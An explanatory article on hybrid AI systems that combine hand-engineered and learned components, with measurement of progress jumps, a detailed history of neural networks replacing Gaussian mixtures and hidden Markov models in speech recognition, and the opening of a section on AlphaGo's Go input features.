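# Hybrid AI systems in the handover from hand-engineered methods to general learning

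## What a hybrid system is and how to tell a gradual handover from an abrupt one

A hybrid AI system combines parts that people designed by hand with parts that a computer learned from data, and it needs both to work. Several fields of artificial intelligence used such systems for a time as they moved from hand-built methods to general learning methods. Does this intermediate stage spread the change over time, or does most of the change still happen at once, when the learned part is added? The answer depends a good deal on what one measures, and it bears on a wider dispute over whether AI progress is continuous or comes in jumps.

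### Engineered and learned components

An engineered component is one whose rules or features people wrote from knowledge of the domain. It still counts as engineered even if its designers tuned some of its numbers on data. The chess program Stockfish long used such a component to evaluate positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, experts handcrafted a set of chess concepts, and the project tested and tuned the resulting formula on its own testing platform.

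A learned component gets its behaviour mainly from training a general model on data. The model is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The network has layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed curve to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training uses examples that come with a correct answer, called a label. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times, often with millions of examples. People still choose the network's layout, the data and the input features (the quantities the model receives), but they do not write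 the rules that lead from input to output.

An end-to-end system is one trained model that maps the raw input to the final output, but in practice people use the term more loosely. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, list eight meanings in speech recognition alone, including training all parts jointly and doing without pronunciation dictionaries. They settle on an integrated model that avoids separately obtained sources of knowledge. Few systems are end-to-end in every detail. Even the models in their survey typically start from a hand-designed summary of the sound, its energy in a set of frequency bands, rather than from the sound wave itself.

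### How the parts join

Speech recognition illustrates the arrangements well because its classical design had clearly separated parts. Prabhavalkar and colleagues divide it into four components: one extracts features from the audio, an acoustic model relates those features to speech sounds, a language model estimates which word sequences are likely, and a search combines the evidence to find the best sentence. The acoustic model used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of hidden states and can therefore accommodate faster or slower speech.

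A network can feed features to an engineered system. In what speech researchers call the tandem approach, a network processes the audio, and its outputs are added to the features that the acoustic model already receives. Everything downstream works as before.

A network can also replace one module. In speech recognition, it replaces the Gaussian mixture, an older statistical model that scored how well a slice of audio fits each state of the hidden Markov model. Speech researchers reserve the word "hybrid" for this arrangement, though the tandem approach is also a hybrid by the definition above. The same pattern appears well outside speech recognition. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) presents a classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz in which the second type loosely couples a neural network to a symbolic problem solver. The standard example is the Go program AlphaGo, which combines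 neural networks with a tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game.

Hand-made features can also feed into the network. Programmers compute quantities they believe matter, and the network learns how to use them. In Stockfish 18, for instance, the developers added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. A sufficiently large network might have learned to work this out from the bare position, but the hand-written code makes that unnecessary.

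An engineered system can also produce the labels used to train a network, a role that is easy to miss because the system need not be part of the finished program. To train a network on short slices of audio, developers need to know which sound each slice contains, and labelling thousands of hours of speech by hand is too laborious. Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which an older recogniser aligns the known transcript with the audio and the network trains on the result. Other methods need no such alignment. Stockfish's developers did something similar when they trained their network on evaluations of millions of positions, obtained by searching some moves ahead. Kautz also has a category for systems in which symbolic knowledge goes into the training set. Developers can therefore remove an engineered component from the running system while the network's weights still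 partly reflect its outputs, so counting the remaining hand-written code understates the component's contribution.

### Entry, exit and three senses of "gradual"

The handover is the period from the first competitive learned component to the removal of most engineered ones. Within it, entry is when developers add a learned component to the leading system, and exit is when they remove the engineered part it displaced.

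The handover in speech recognition looks much slower when dated from the first experiments with neural networks than when dated from their entry. According to *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020), researchers were already combining networks with hidden Markov models in the 1990s, with results close to the best of the time. Gaussian mixtures nevertheless became the dominant approach, and networks overtook them only when more computing power allowed deeper models.

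Separating entry from exit also helps show whether a hybrid stage makes the handover more gradual. Suppose a field improves greatly as it moves from a fully engineered system to an end-to-end one. If the improvement is spread over entry, the years of hybrid work and exit, the hybrid stage has divided one large step into smaller ones. If nearly all of it comes at entry, the hybrid has only made the jump happen earlier.

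Three things can each be gradual or abrupt during a handover:

- the performance score of the best system;
- the share of the system that is learned;
- the use of the learned component in products that people actually have.

The score and the code need not change together, as Stockfish shows. Its developers added the network on 6 August 2020, and the score rose at once, but the code changed in stages. The network was off by default at first. A patch described by the Chessprogramming wiki then used it only where the two sides' material was fairly balanced and left other positions to the handcrafted formula. This mixture became the default the same month. The formula stayed in the code until Stockfish 16.1, more than four major versions after the network's first official release. The learned share does not always rise. The threat inputs of version 18 put some hand-designed knowledge back, and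 in Stockfish 19 the developers removed the redundant threat inputs and added new features for pairs of pawns.

Some users got the network later than others. When the first release with the network came out, the free chess website Lichess reported that this release was much stronger than the previous version, but offered only the classical evaluation for analysis on users' own devices, because the network ran disproportionately slowly in web browsers. Lichess added the network for those users with the following release, after a contributor had fixed the slowdown.

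### Elo, and what a rating difference means

Of the three, the score is the easiest to measure, though the units need some care. In games the usual unit is Elo, a rating scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo on which the difference in points between two players gives the expected score between them. A win counts as one, a draw as half and a loss as zero. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation, gives the formula for player A, with rating R_A, against player B, with rating R_B:

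E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A is rated 200 points above B, the exponent is −0.5 and the expected score is about 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games. A lead of 80 rating points, roughly the minimum that Stockfish's developers first reported for their network, gives about 0.61. FIDE (2023) calls the scale itself arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. Real results may also not follow the formula. FIDE found that human results had drifted from the predictions, and compressed its whole rating system in March 2024 to bring the two back into line.

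Draws are a further problem with the Elo scale among very strong programs. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. This is a convincing victory, yet the winner's score is 58.5%, which the formula converts to a lead of only about 60 points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give a lead of about 390. Testers can reduce draws by starting games from positions that favour one side, but then the rating difference depends partly on the positions they picked. It also depends on the pool of opponents. A small Elo gain late in a program's history may therefore reflect as much real improvement as a large one earlier.

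### Measuring a jump in years of prior trend

Comparing jumps across fields requires a common unit, because Elo points cannot be compared with word error rates, the usual score in speech recognition (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has measured jumps in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group calculates the number of years the previous trend would have needed to produce an advance of that size.

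In an invented example, the best word error rate falls from 30% to 26% over four years, or one percentage point a year, and a new system reaches 20% a year later. That six-point gain would have taken six years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts subtracts the one year that passed and calls the remaining five years the size of the discontinuity. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) counts ten years or more as substantial and a hundred or more as large. The researchers also judged case by case whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to mean much, and if so, they called the discontinuity "robust".

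The measure is useful, but several choices can move the result a long way.

The first is the metric. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that features of individual products, such as the size of ships, showed 4.6 discontinuities per trend on average, against 0.7 for all other metrics. Measures of how well a thing did its main job were also smoother than measures of secondary features. For AI, this is a reason to look at the score on the task itself. A metric such as "share of systems that use a neural network" will jump whenever a better method displaces a worse one, regardless of how much performance changes.

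Short baselines are a second difficulty. If the only earlier data in the invented example were from the last two years, and the error rate had fallen by just half a point a year in that time, the same six-point gain would equal twelve years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examines a real case. AlexNet was a neural network that mislabelled 16.4% of the images in a 2012 competition, where every earlier entry had mislabelled at least a quarter. The competition had been running for only two years, too short a time to show the shape of the trend before AlexNet. A baseline can also include the jump it should be compared with. Stockfish's developers reported a gain of about 80 Elo a year over the five years up to version 14, but they added the neural network during those five years, so the figure doesn't measure the trend before it.

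The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Going from 50% errors to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%, although both are a gain of one point, and error rates have to flatten out as they approach zero. One remedy is to track the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error rate. For AlexNet, AI Impacts got a jump of three years with the plain error rate, four with the logarithm and six with the reciprocal. The result also depends on the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens towards a limit.

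A ten-year threshold is coarse for AI, where a whole series of scores may cover less time than that. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more in the Elo rating of the best program on a Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. A four-year jump in 2008 stood out from an otherwise very regular trend. The series ends two years before Stockfish added its neural network, so we can't use it to judge the effect of that change.

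A jump is also different from a change in the rate of progress. Grace counted fifteen trends in which that rate changed sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Still, a learned component could add little when it enters and then improve much faster than the part it replaced. Its entry would then look small when measured in years of prior trend, even though it changed the course of the field.

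### Ablation

Many causes affect historical scores at once. For the 2008 jump, AI Impacts notes that the Swedish testers moved some programs to faster computers at about the same time as a strong new program took the lead. Researchers can separate such causes with an ablation, an experiment in which they remove one component from a system, keep everything else as similar as they can, and measure how much performance changes. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, borrowed the word from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition because nobody could tell how much each part of a recogniser was contributing.

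An ablation can test how a hybrid would perform without its engineered part. If performance barely falls, the developers could probably have removed the part already. A large fall shows that the hybrid still depends on it, though a larger network or more data might make up the difference later. The result also depends on whether the researchers retrained the network after the removal, because a network that learned to work alongside a component may do badly without it at first and recover once it has trained alone. When two components do overlapping work, an ablation can understate their importance, because removing either one on its own will seem harmless.

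### The choice of cases

Comparing how a field enters the hybrid stage with how it leaves requires public scores from before, during and after that stage. Six cases have them: speech recognition, Go, chess and shogi, machine translation, protein structure prediction and olympiad geometry. Chess and shogi count as one case because the neural evaluation passed from one game to the other.

Choosing cases this way leaves out the many fields where no handover happened. According to *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), most robots and autonomous vehicles are still neural modules inside a symbolic system. Some developers also keep the engineered part on purpose. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a case study on online hate speech, describes legal systems that confine the network to narrow tasks within an explicit structure, sometimes written by experts,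 so that people can follow the reasoning. The six cases can therefore show how a handover went, but not how often hybrids give way to learned systems.

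## Speech recognition: neural networks inside hidden Markov models

Researchers put neural networks into speech recognisers around 1990 and again around 2010. The two designs were nearly the same, with the network taking over one calculation in an otherwise unchanged system. Only the second attempt displaced the older method of doing that calculation. The rest of the old system took longer to remove, and many commercial products still had it in the early 2020s.

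### The recogniser before neural networks

The older kind of recogniser looks for the most probable sentence given the sound. Renals, Morgan and colleagues (1994), in *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition*, use Bayes' rule to split this problem into parts that different components can handle:

P(sentence | sound) = p(sound | sentence) × P(sentence) / p(sound)

The acoustic model supplies the first term on the right, which is how likely the sound would be if someone had spoken the sentence. The language model supplies the second, the probability that someone would say the sentence. The recogniser can ignore p(sound) when comparing candidate sentences because it is the same for all of them.

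A hand-designed program first converts the audio into frames, which are short lists of numbers that each describe a window of sound about 20 milliseconds wide. A new window starts every 10 milliseconds. The numbers were often mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise how the sound's energy is spread over frequencies, together with their rates of change. Hinton, Deng and colleagues call this step "highly engineered" in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012). Its designers meant it to discard information that does not help to tell sounds apart and to put the rest into a form that suited the next component.

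The hidden Markov model represents the order of the sounds. English has around 60 basic speech sounds, or phones, and each phone gets a small model that commonly has three states, roughly for the phone's beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next one, and each choice has a probability. For a drawn-out vowel, the model stays in the states longer. People also pronounce a phone differently depending on its neighbours, so later systems had a separate model, called a triphone, for each combination of a phone and its two neighbours. There are far too many triphones to train one by one, so developers let similar states share their parameters. Even with this sharing, a recogniser for telephone calls that Microsoft researchers used in 2011 had 9,304 distinct states.

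A Gaussian mixture then scores how well a frame fits a state. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution, and a mixture adds up several of them so that each can cover a different cluster of examples of the same sound. The Microsoft recogniser had 40 Gaussians per state. A pronunciation dictionary lists the phones that make up each word, sometimes with alternatives. In *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, Bourlard and Morgan give the example of a model for "cat" with a path that skips the final burst of the "t", which speakers often leave out. The language model was typically a trigram model, which estimates the probability of a word from the two words before it, using counts from a large body of text. Finally, a search finds the path through the states and words with the best combined score.

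People chose the features, phones, pronunciations, order of the states and bell-shaped (Gaussian) form of the distributions. A computer fitted the Gaussians and the word probabilities to data. Speech recognition was therefore already statistical before the handover, in which a neural network replaced a narrow trained model with a more general one.

The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words equally. If someone says "turn the kitchen lights off" and the recogniser prints "turn kitchen light off now", one word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra. Three errors for five spoken words give a rate of 60%. Speech researchers usually report improvements in relative terms, so they call a fall from 20% to 15% a 25% reduction.

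### Fitting the network into the Markov model

The network reads a frame, usually with several frames on either side, and outputs a probability for every state. This is p(state | sound), but the Markov model needs p(sound | state). Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

Here too, p(sound) is the same for every state at a given frame and does not affect the comparison. The recogniser can therefore divide each network output by that state's share of the training frames. Researchers call the result a scaled likelihood.

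Suppose silence makes up 20% of the training frames and a state belonging to the sound "th" makes up 0.5%. For one frame, the network gives silence a probability of 0.30 and the "th" state 0.06, and spreads the remainder over other states. Silence comes out five times as likely, but only because it is so common in training. Dividing each probability by the state's share of the training frames gives silence a score of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 and the "th" state 0.06 / 0.005 = 12, so the "th" state fits the frame eight times better.

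The division is needed because the dictionary and the language model already contain information about how common each sound is, and without it the recogniser would count that information twice. Renals and colleagues also point out that a speech database is usually much smaller than the text used to build the language model, so its frequencies are a poorer guide. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011), in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, found the division very important when the training recordings contained long silences, but Hinton and colleagues report that it has little effect on some tasks.

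The conversion also assumes that the network's outputs are probabilities. Hervé Bourlard and Christian Wellekens proved that a network trained to classify estimates these probabilities if it is large enough and training reaches the lowest possible error. Training rarely gets that far, but Bourlard and Morgan report that the outputs of networks trained on a lot of speech were still close to the probabilities.

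The training labels, one state for every frame, came from the older recogniser's alignment of the transcripts with the audio, a procedure called forced alignment. Yu, Seide and Li (2012), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, give the recipe in full:

1. Train a complete recogniser with Gaussian mixtures.
2. Use it to align the training transcripts with the audio.
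3. Train the network to predict the aligned state of each frame.
4. Put the network in the place of the mixtures.
5. Align the data again with this new hybrid, and train the network further on the new labels.

The network's training labels could only be as good as the alignment that produced them, and their quality affected its accuracy. Dahl and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on three sets of labels. It transcribed 70.3% of spoken search requests perfectly with labels from a basic mixture system, 70.7% with labels from a better-trained mixture system and 71.7% with labels from an earlier hybrid. The network also reused the older system's phone set and grouping of triphone states.

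This arrangement made neural networks easy to adopt. Dahl and colleagues note that a team could build the hybrid with "only minimal modifications" to an existing recogniser, and that any improvement to the old system's states would carry over to the network through the labels.

### Why the hybrids of the 1990s did not take over

Almost all of this was in place by the early 1990s. In *Connectionist Approaches to the Use of Markov Models for Speech Recognition*, Bourlard, Morgan and Wooters (1990) argued that a network would be better at telling sounds apart and could combine several kinds of evidence, including neighbouring frames, without restrictive assumptions about their distribution or independence. Gaussian mixtures in their usual form work well only on roughly uncorrelated inputs, but successive frames of speech are strongly correlated.

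The early results were respectable. Renals and colleagues report that a network improved a state-of-the-art recogniser on Resource Management, a test with a vocabulary of 991 words. In *Context-Dependent Connectionist Probability Estimation* (1994), Franco and colleagues let their network take account of neighbouring phones and cut word errors by an average of 28% compared with their earlier hybrid. ABBOT, a hybrid from Cambridge University, slightly outperformed the other leading European systems in the SQALE evaluation, and according to Bourlard and Morgan it needed about a tenth of the computing. They concede that the best systems without networks did better on some tasks with a large amount of training data, which was a serious weakness because the field's datasets kept growing.

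Hinton and colleagues blame the hardware and training methods of the time, which were inadequate for training networks with many layers on large datasets. Networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) did improve on Gaussian mixtures, but not by enough to challenge a method that had been refined for years. Developers could also train mixtures on many computers at once, which was much harder with networks. The main practical use of networks in those years was therefore the tandem approach, which kept the mixtures.

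Yu and colleagues add another cause. The early networks predicted phone states without regard to neighbouring phones, so they had only dozens of outputs, while the mixtures distinguished thousands of triphone states. Researchers had long assumed that a network could not accurately predict thousands of states.

The experiments of Dahl and colleagues allow a rough check on these explanations because they included a network much like those of the 1990s. With one hidden layer and phone states that ignored context, it transcribed 59.3% of the development requests correctly, compared with 62.9% for a basic mixture system. Switching its outputs to triphone states raised the score to 68.1%, above the best mixture system's 65.5%. Going from one hidden layer to five added another 2.2 points. On this task, at least, the choice of outputs mattered more than depth, and researchers had mostly ruled out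 triphone outputs for years. Dahl and colleagues also had far more computing power to make triphone outputs work, since a graphics processor made their training about 30 times faster.

### The results of 2009 to 2012

The revival began on TIMIT, a small collection of recordings that researchers use for quick comparisons. Systems are scored by phone error rate, which is like word error rate but counts phones. Hinton and colleagues compare results on its core test set of 192 sentences. The best deep networks had error rates of 20.5% to 20.7%, compared with 21.7% for the best mixture system and 25.6% for an earlier one. The networks led by only about a point, and another group had achieved a similar improvement at about the same time with conventional techniques borrowed from larger tasks. Hinton and colleagues also warn that gains on TIMIT often fail to carry over to larger tasks.

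Dahl and colleagues then tried a real application, Bing's mobile voice search, in which people asked for businesses and places over noisy phone connections. They trained on 24 hours of speech and tested on 12,758 requests. Requests averaged just over two words, so they counted a request as correct only if every word was right. Their best mixture system got 63.8% right and the five-layer hybrid got 69.6%, a 16% reduction in errors. An older mixture system trained on 2,100 hours of the same kind of speech had reached only 62.9%, although it used a simpler training method and many of its transcripts were unreliable.

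The result that attracted most attention came from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, replaced the Gaussian mixtures and left everything else the same, including the language model. They report the error rate at each step, on a test set whose speakers do not appear in the training data:

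| Acoustic model | Training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, reading one frame | 309 hours | 29.4% |
| The same, with five neighbouring frames on each side | 309 hours | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, same number of weights | 309 hours | 19.6% |
| The same, trained on new alignments from the hybrid | 309 hours | 18.6% |
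| The same, with about two thirds of the weights set to zero | 309 hours | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, several passes, adapted to each speaker | 2,000 hours | 18.6% |

The first and sixth rows give the famous comparison, in which changing a single component cut the error rate by a third. Most of the improvement here came from depth, unlike on Bing. On another Switchboard test set, a network with one hidden layer of 16,000 units was hardly better than a much smaller one.

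The last row suggests a less dramatic jump, because the team's best older recogniser made almost exactly as many errors as the new hybrid. However, the older recogniser needed nearly seven times as much speech and had to process each recording several times. When Seide and colleagues also adapted the hybrid to each speaker, its error rate fell to 16.9%, a 9% improvement on the older recogniser.

Gains on other tasks varied widely. In results that Hinton and colleagues collected from Microsoft, Google and IBM, the hybrid reduced errors by 23% on Google's voice input, 9% on YouTube videos and 7% on broadcast news. The two smallest gains were over mixture systems that already adapted to the speaker, whereas the 309-hour Switchboard baseline did not. Similarly, on the Switchboard team's development set, the deep network's advantage was about 28% without speaker adaptation and about 20% when both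 systems had it. Part of the one-third reduction on Switchboard therefore came from comparing the network with a mixture system that lacked speaker adaptation.

Neural networks could also help without replacing the mixtures. IBM researchers trained a deep network on 50 hours of broadcast news and used it to supply features to a mixture system. The error rate fell from 18.8% to 17.5%, the same as when a network replaced the mixtures. Combining the outputs of the mixture systems with and without network features lowered it to 16.4%.

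Researchers at first credited much of the gain to pretraining, in which each layer learns to model the audio before training on labels begins. Later tests showed that pretraining mattered less. On Switchboard it lowered the word error rate by less than one percentage point, and Hinton and colleagues concluded in retrospect that most of the gain came from using neighbouring frames and predicting context-dependent states.

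### Hand-made features that lost their value

The network made some of the engineering around it unnecessary. Seide and colleagues tested this by adding three standard techniques, one after another, to a mixture system, a shallow network and a deep network.

The first, known as HLDA, compresses the features of each frame from 52 numbers to 39 while trying to keep the information that distinguishes the sounds. The second, vocal tract length normalisation, stretches or squeezes the frequency scale to compensate for the size of the speaker's vocal tract. It tries 20 settings and keeps the one that fits best. The third changes the features further, using a mathematical transformation that the system calculates separately for each speaker. The table shows the relative change in word error rate from each addition.

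| Technique added | Gaussian mixtures | One hidden layer | Seven hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLDA | −8% | 0% | +1% |
| Vocal tract length normalisation | −9% | −7% | −2% |
| Transformation for each speaker | −5% | −4% | −2% |

As the researchers had expected, the compression helped neither network. Correcting for vocal tract length helped the shallow network nearly as much as it helped the mixtures, but the deep network had mostly learned to make this correction itself, which surprised the researchers. On their other test set, the deep network gained somewhat more from the correction, at 5%. Adaptation to the speaker remained more useful. When the researchers gave the deep network a transformation calculated by the mixture system, its errors fell by 5%, as much as the mixtures gained. The network could not replace this step, perhaps because it processes only about a tenth of a second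 of speech at a time, which gives little evidence of who is speaking.

Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients had become a slight disadvantage. The last step in computing them makes the numbers roughly independent of one another, which Gaussian mixtures need but neural networks do not. On TIMIT, the best networks had a phone error rate of 22.4% with these coefficients and 20.7% when researchers skipped that step and supplied the energies in the frequency bands directly. During the hybrid stage, developers could thus remove some engineered parts without losing accuracy, and removing others improved it slightly.

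### Removing the Markov model

The larger parts, which were the Markov model, the dictionary and the forced alignments, were harder to remove. They all helped to solve the same problem. A recording has many more frames than the text has letters, and the transcript doesn't show which frames go with which letter. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* dates the main move towards end-to-end models from 2015. Three designs became common, and each solves this problem inside the network.

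In connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, the network outputs either a letter or a special blank for every frame. A simple rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. Prabhavalkar and colleagues illustrate it with the word "see". Writing the blank as a dash, one valid output over ten frames is

s – – e e – e e – –

The blank between the two groups of "e" keeps them apart, so the rule yields two letters. Many other sequences also reduce to "see", and training increases the sum of their probabilities, so no one has to specify the correct alignment. Because CTC treats the outputs at different frames as independent given the audio, it is poor at modeling which letters and words tend to go together.

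In an attention model, an encoder converts the whole recording into a series of vectors, and a decoder writes the text piece by piece. For each piece, the decoder calculates how much weight to give each part of the recording. It also uses the text it has already written, which removes the independence assumption. But in its basic form the model can't start writing until the speaker has finished, so it is unsuitable for live transcription.

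A transducer keeps the blank and adds a second network that takes as input the text produced so far. It needs only the audio up to the present moment, so it can print words as people speak. Li (2021) reports in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* that this made it the most popular end-to-end design in industry. However, transducers tend to delay a word until they have received more of the audio. One remedy Li describes is to restrict training to alignments close to a reference alignment, which brings back some of the reliance on reference alignments that the design had removed.

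For several years hybrids remained more accurate. *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Lüscher, Beck and colleagues, 2019) compared hybrid and attention models trained on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of people reading books aloud. The best hybrid had a word error rate of 2.3% on clear test recordings and 5.0% on more difficult ones, against 2.8% and 9.3% for the best attention model. With only 100 hours of training speech, the rates were 5.8% and 18.6% for the hybrid and 14.7% and 40.8% for the attention model. The 100-hour comparison exaggerates the difference, since only the hybrid had a separate language model.

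Neither system used data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering existing recordings. The same paper lists another team's attention model that did, and its scores of 2.5% and 5.8% were close to the hybrid's. The end-to-end models were at a disadvantage partly because they needed more data, and augmentation was an easy way to get more out of the existing recordings.

By 2023, end-to-end systems had overtaken hybrids. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report error rates on LibriSpeech of 2.3% and 4.9% for the best hybrids, and 1.8% and 3.7% for the best end-to-end systems. Many of the later gains on LibriSpeech came from training on large amounts of untranscribed speech, so model design doesn't explain all of the improvement. On Switchboard, with about 300 hours of training speech, the best hybrid had an error rate of 6.6% and the best end-to-end system 5.4%.

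These Switchboard figures make it possible to compare entry and exit on one benchmark, since Seide and colleagues used the same test material and the same amount of training speech:

| Stage | Word error rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Entry: from mixtures to the first deep hybrid | 23.6% to 16.1% | 32% |
| Hybrid years: from the first deep hybrid to the best one | 16.1% to 6.6% | 59% |
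| Exit: from the best hybrid to the best end-to-end system | 6.6% to 5.4% | 18% |

Adding neural networks to hidden Markov systems brought a large improvement for a change to one component. The hybrid years that followed brought a larger total improvement in many smaller steps, and the move to end-to-end systems brought the smallest. The hybrid stage did spread the gains over time in speech recognition, mostly because the networks kept improving after they were introduced. This comparison is rough because language models also became neural during those years, and because hybrid and end-to-end systems improved in parallel, so the end-to-end system did not simply start from the best hybrid. These papers also do not report how fast Switchboard error rates were falling before 2011, so they do not show how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have matched the gain from introducing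 neural networks.

### Benchmarks and products

Li of Microsoft wrote in 2021 that end-to-end models had the best accuracy on most benchmarks, but that a large proportion of commercial systems still used hybrids. Besides accuracy, companies wanted live output, short delays and the ability to adapt a recogniser to a new speaker or subject, and they had spent decades optimising the traditional design for these requirements.

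Google is a partial exception. As Prabhavalkar and colleagues recount, it launched its first live end-to-end recogniser on the Pixel 4 phone in 2019, the same year the hybrid won the LibriSpeech comparison. A transducer produced candidate sentences and an attention model rescored them. End-to-end models are small, which is a great advantage on a phone. Google worked on reducing the delay for the Pixel 5 in 2020, and the 2021 version for the Pixel 6 was significantly better than an 80-gigabyte model that ran in its data centres. The order of adoption therefore depended on the product as well as on accuracy.

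Even Google's first version kept an engineered aid called contextual biasing, which makes the recogniser more likely to choose words that fit the situation. The survey describes it as critical for accuracy across different kinds of request. It also notes that a separate language model often improves end-to-end recognisers, even though these can learn about wording from their transcripts. Text is much easier to collect than transcribed speech, so a language model can make up for a shortage of speech data. Developers can also replace the language model when they move to a new subject such as medicine.

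In 2023 the same authors found that end-to-end models were still more dominant in research than in commercial use. This is partly because an end-to-end model replaced a company's dictionary, search and language model all at once, along with the methods the company had developed for adapting and correcting them. In 2011, a company could add a neural network to its recogniser and keep those parts.

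### Recognisers built on language models

By 2026, researchers comparing current recognisers could leave out hidden Markov models. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tests nine openly available models, chosen partly for their places on a public leaderboard in February 2026, and sorts them into three generations. The first is a CTC model with no language model. The second contains versions of Whisper, whose decoder learned about wording from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. The third contains five models, from the Qwen3-ASR, Canary-Qwen and Granite-Speech families, that pass the audio into a large language model already trained on text.

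*SLAM-LLM* (2026) describes how to build such a system. In its experiments, a speech encoder turns the recording into 50 vectors a second, which the system reduces to 10. A small network called a projector then converts them into the kind of vectors that the language model normally receives for pieces of text. Developers can train only the projector and leave the encoder and the language model unchanged. Training it on 1,000 hours of speech takes about four hours on four graphics processors.

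The old division between an acoustic part and a language part has thus returned, but both parts are now learned. These systems do not quite meet the strict definition of end-to-end, because the language model is a separately obtained source of knowledge. Researchers are still studying how best to connect the parts. *LLMs and Speech* (2026) compares integrating a language model into the recogniser with combining the two, and *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) examines phonemes, the sound units of the old pronunciation dictionaries, as an alternative to the learned projector.

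*LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) drops the separate speech encoder, so the language model works from the spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at each frequency changes over time. The spectrogram descends from the hand-designed analysis at the front of the old recogniser, and it has outlasted the Gaussian mixtures, the Markov model and the dictionary. Networks can work without it, though. Lüscher and colleagues list an earlier system that used the raw sound wave and had a 3.4% error rate on the clear LibriSpeech recordings, slightly lower than the other end-to-end systems published before theirs without data augmentation. Developers have had less reason to remove the spectrogram than the other parts because it takes little computation and needs no dictionary or alignment.

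## Go: AlphaGo's hand-made input features and their removal

The handover in Go was much faster than the one in speech recognition. It ran from the first strong neural networks in 2014 to a program with almost no hand-made Go knowledge in 2017, and Google DeepMind built the leading system for most of that time. DeepMind removed the hand-made parts while also changing other things, so it is hard to tell how their removal affected playing strength. In 2019, a developer with far fewer computers used some of the hand-made parts again in another program.

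### The game and Monte Carlo tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. When a group has no liberties left, the opponent captures it and takes it off the board. White receives a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. The player who holds more of the board at the end, after counting komi, wins.

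A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. No program can search all the continuations of either game. Chess programs look some moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody managed to write a good formula for Go, where a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies.

Monte Carlo tree search does without such a formula by playing games to the end. It repeats four steps thousands of times:

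1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree of moves it has already examined. At each point it picks a move that has done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. From there it plays both sides to the end of the game with quick, partly random moves. Programmers call this a rollout.
4. It adds the result to the record of every position on the path. A position with 20 wins in 30 trials now has, say, 21 in 31.

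The program then plays the move it has tried most often. Good moves get more trials, so the tree grows deepest along the most relevant lines of play.

With random rollouts, this method reached only a weak amateur level. Programmers improved it by adding knowledge of Go, both to guide the choice of moves in the tree and to make the rollouts more realistic. Crazy Stone, for example, extracted common patterns of stones from expert games and fitted a weight to each, which let it predict 35% of expert moves. The best programs reached a strong amateur level. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015) attributes most of the recent progress to this kind of knowledge and reports that many researchers considered such knowledge the main bottleneck.

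### The networks before AlphaGo

Maddison and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a type developed for images, to predict the next move in human games. The network slides small filters over the board, computing each filter's output at a point from that point and its near neighbours. Its input was a stack of 36 planes, 19-by-19 grids that each encoded one fact about every point. The planes encoded the stones, recent moves, legal moves, each group's liberties now and after a move, the number of stones a move would capture, the player's rank, and whether a move would capture something in a ladder.

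A ladder is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a stone and the other extends to escape, so that the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The defender loses the whole chain if the chase reaches the edge, but usually escapes if it reaches a friendly stone. Beginners learn ladders early, but they are difficult for a network that works with small neighbourhoods, because a stone on the far side of the board can decide the outcome.

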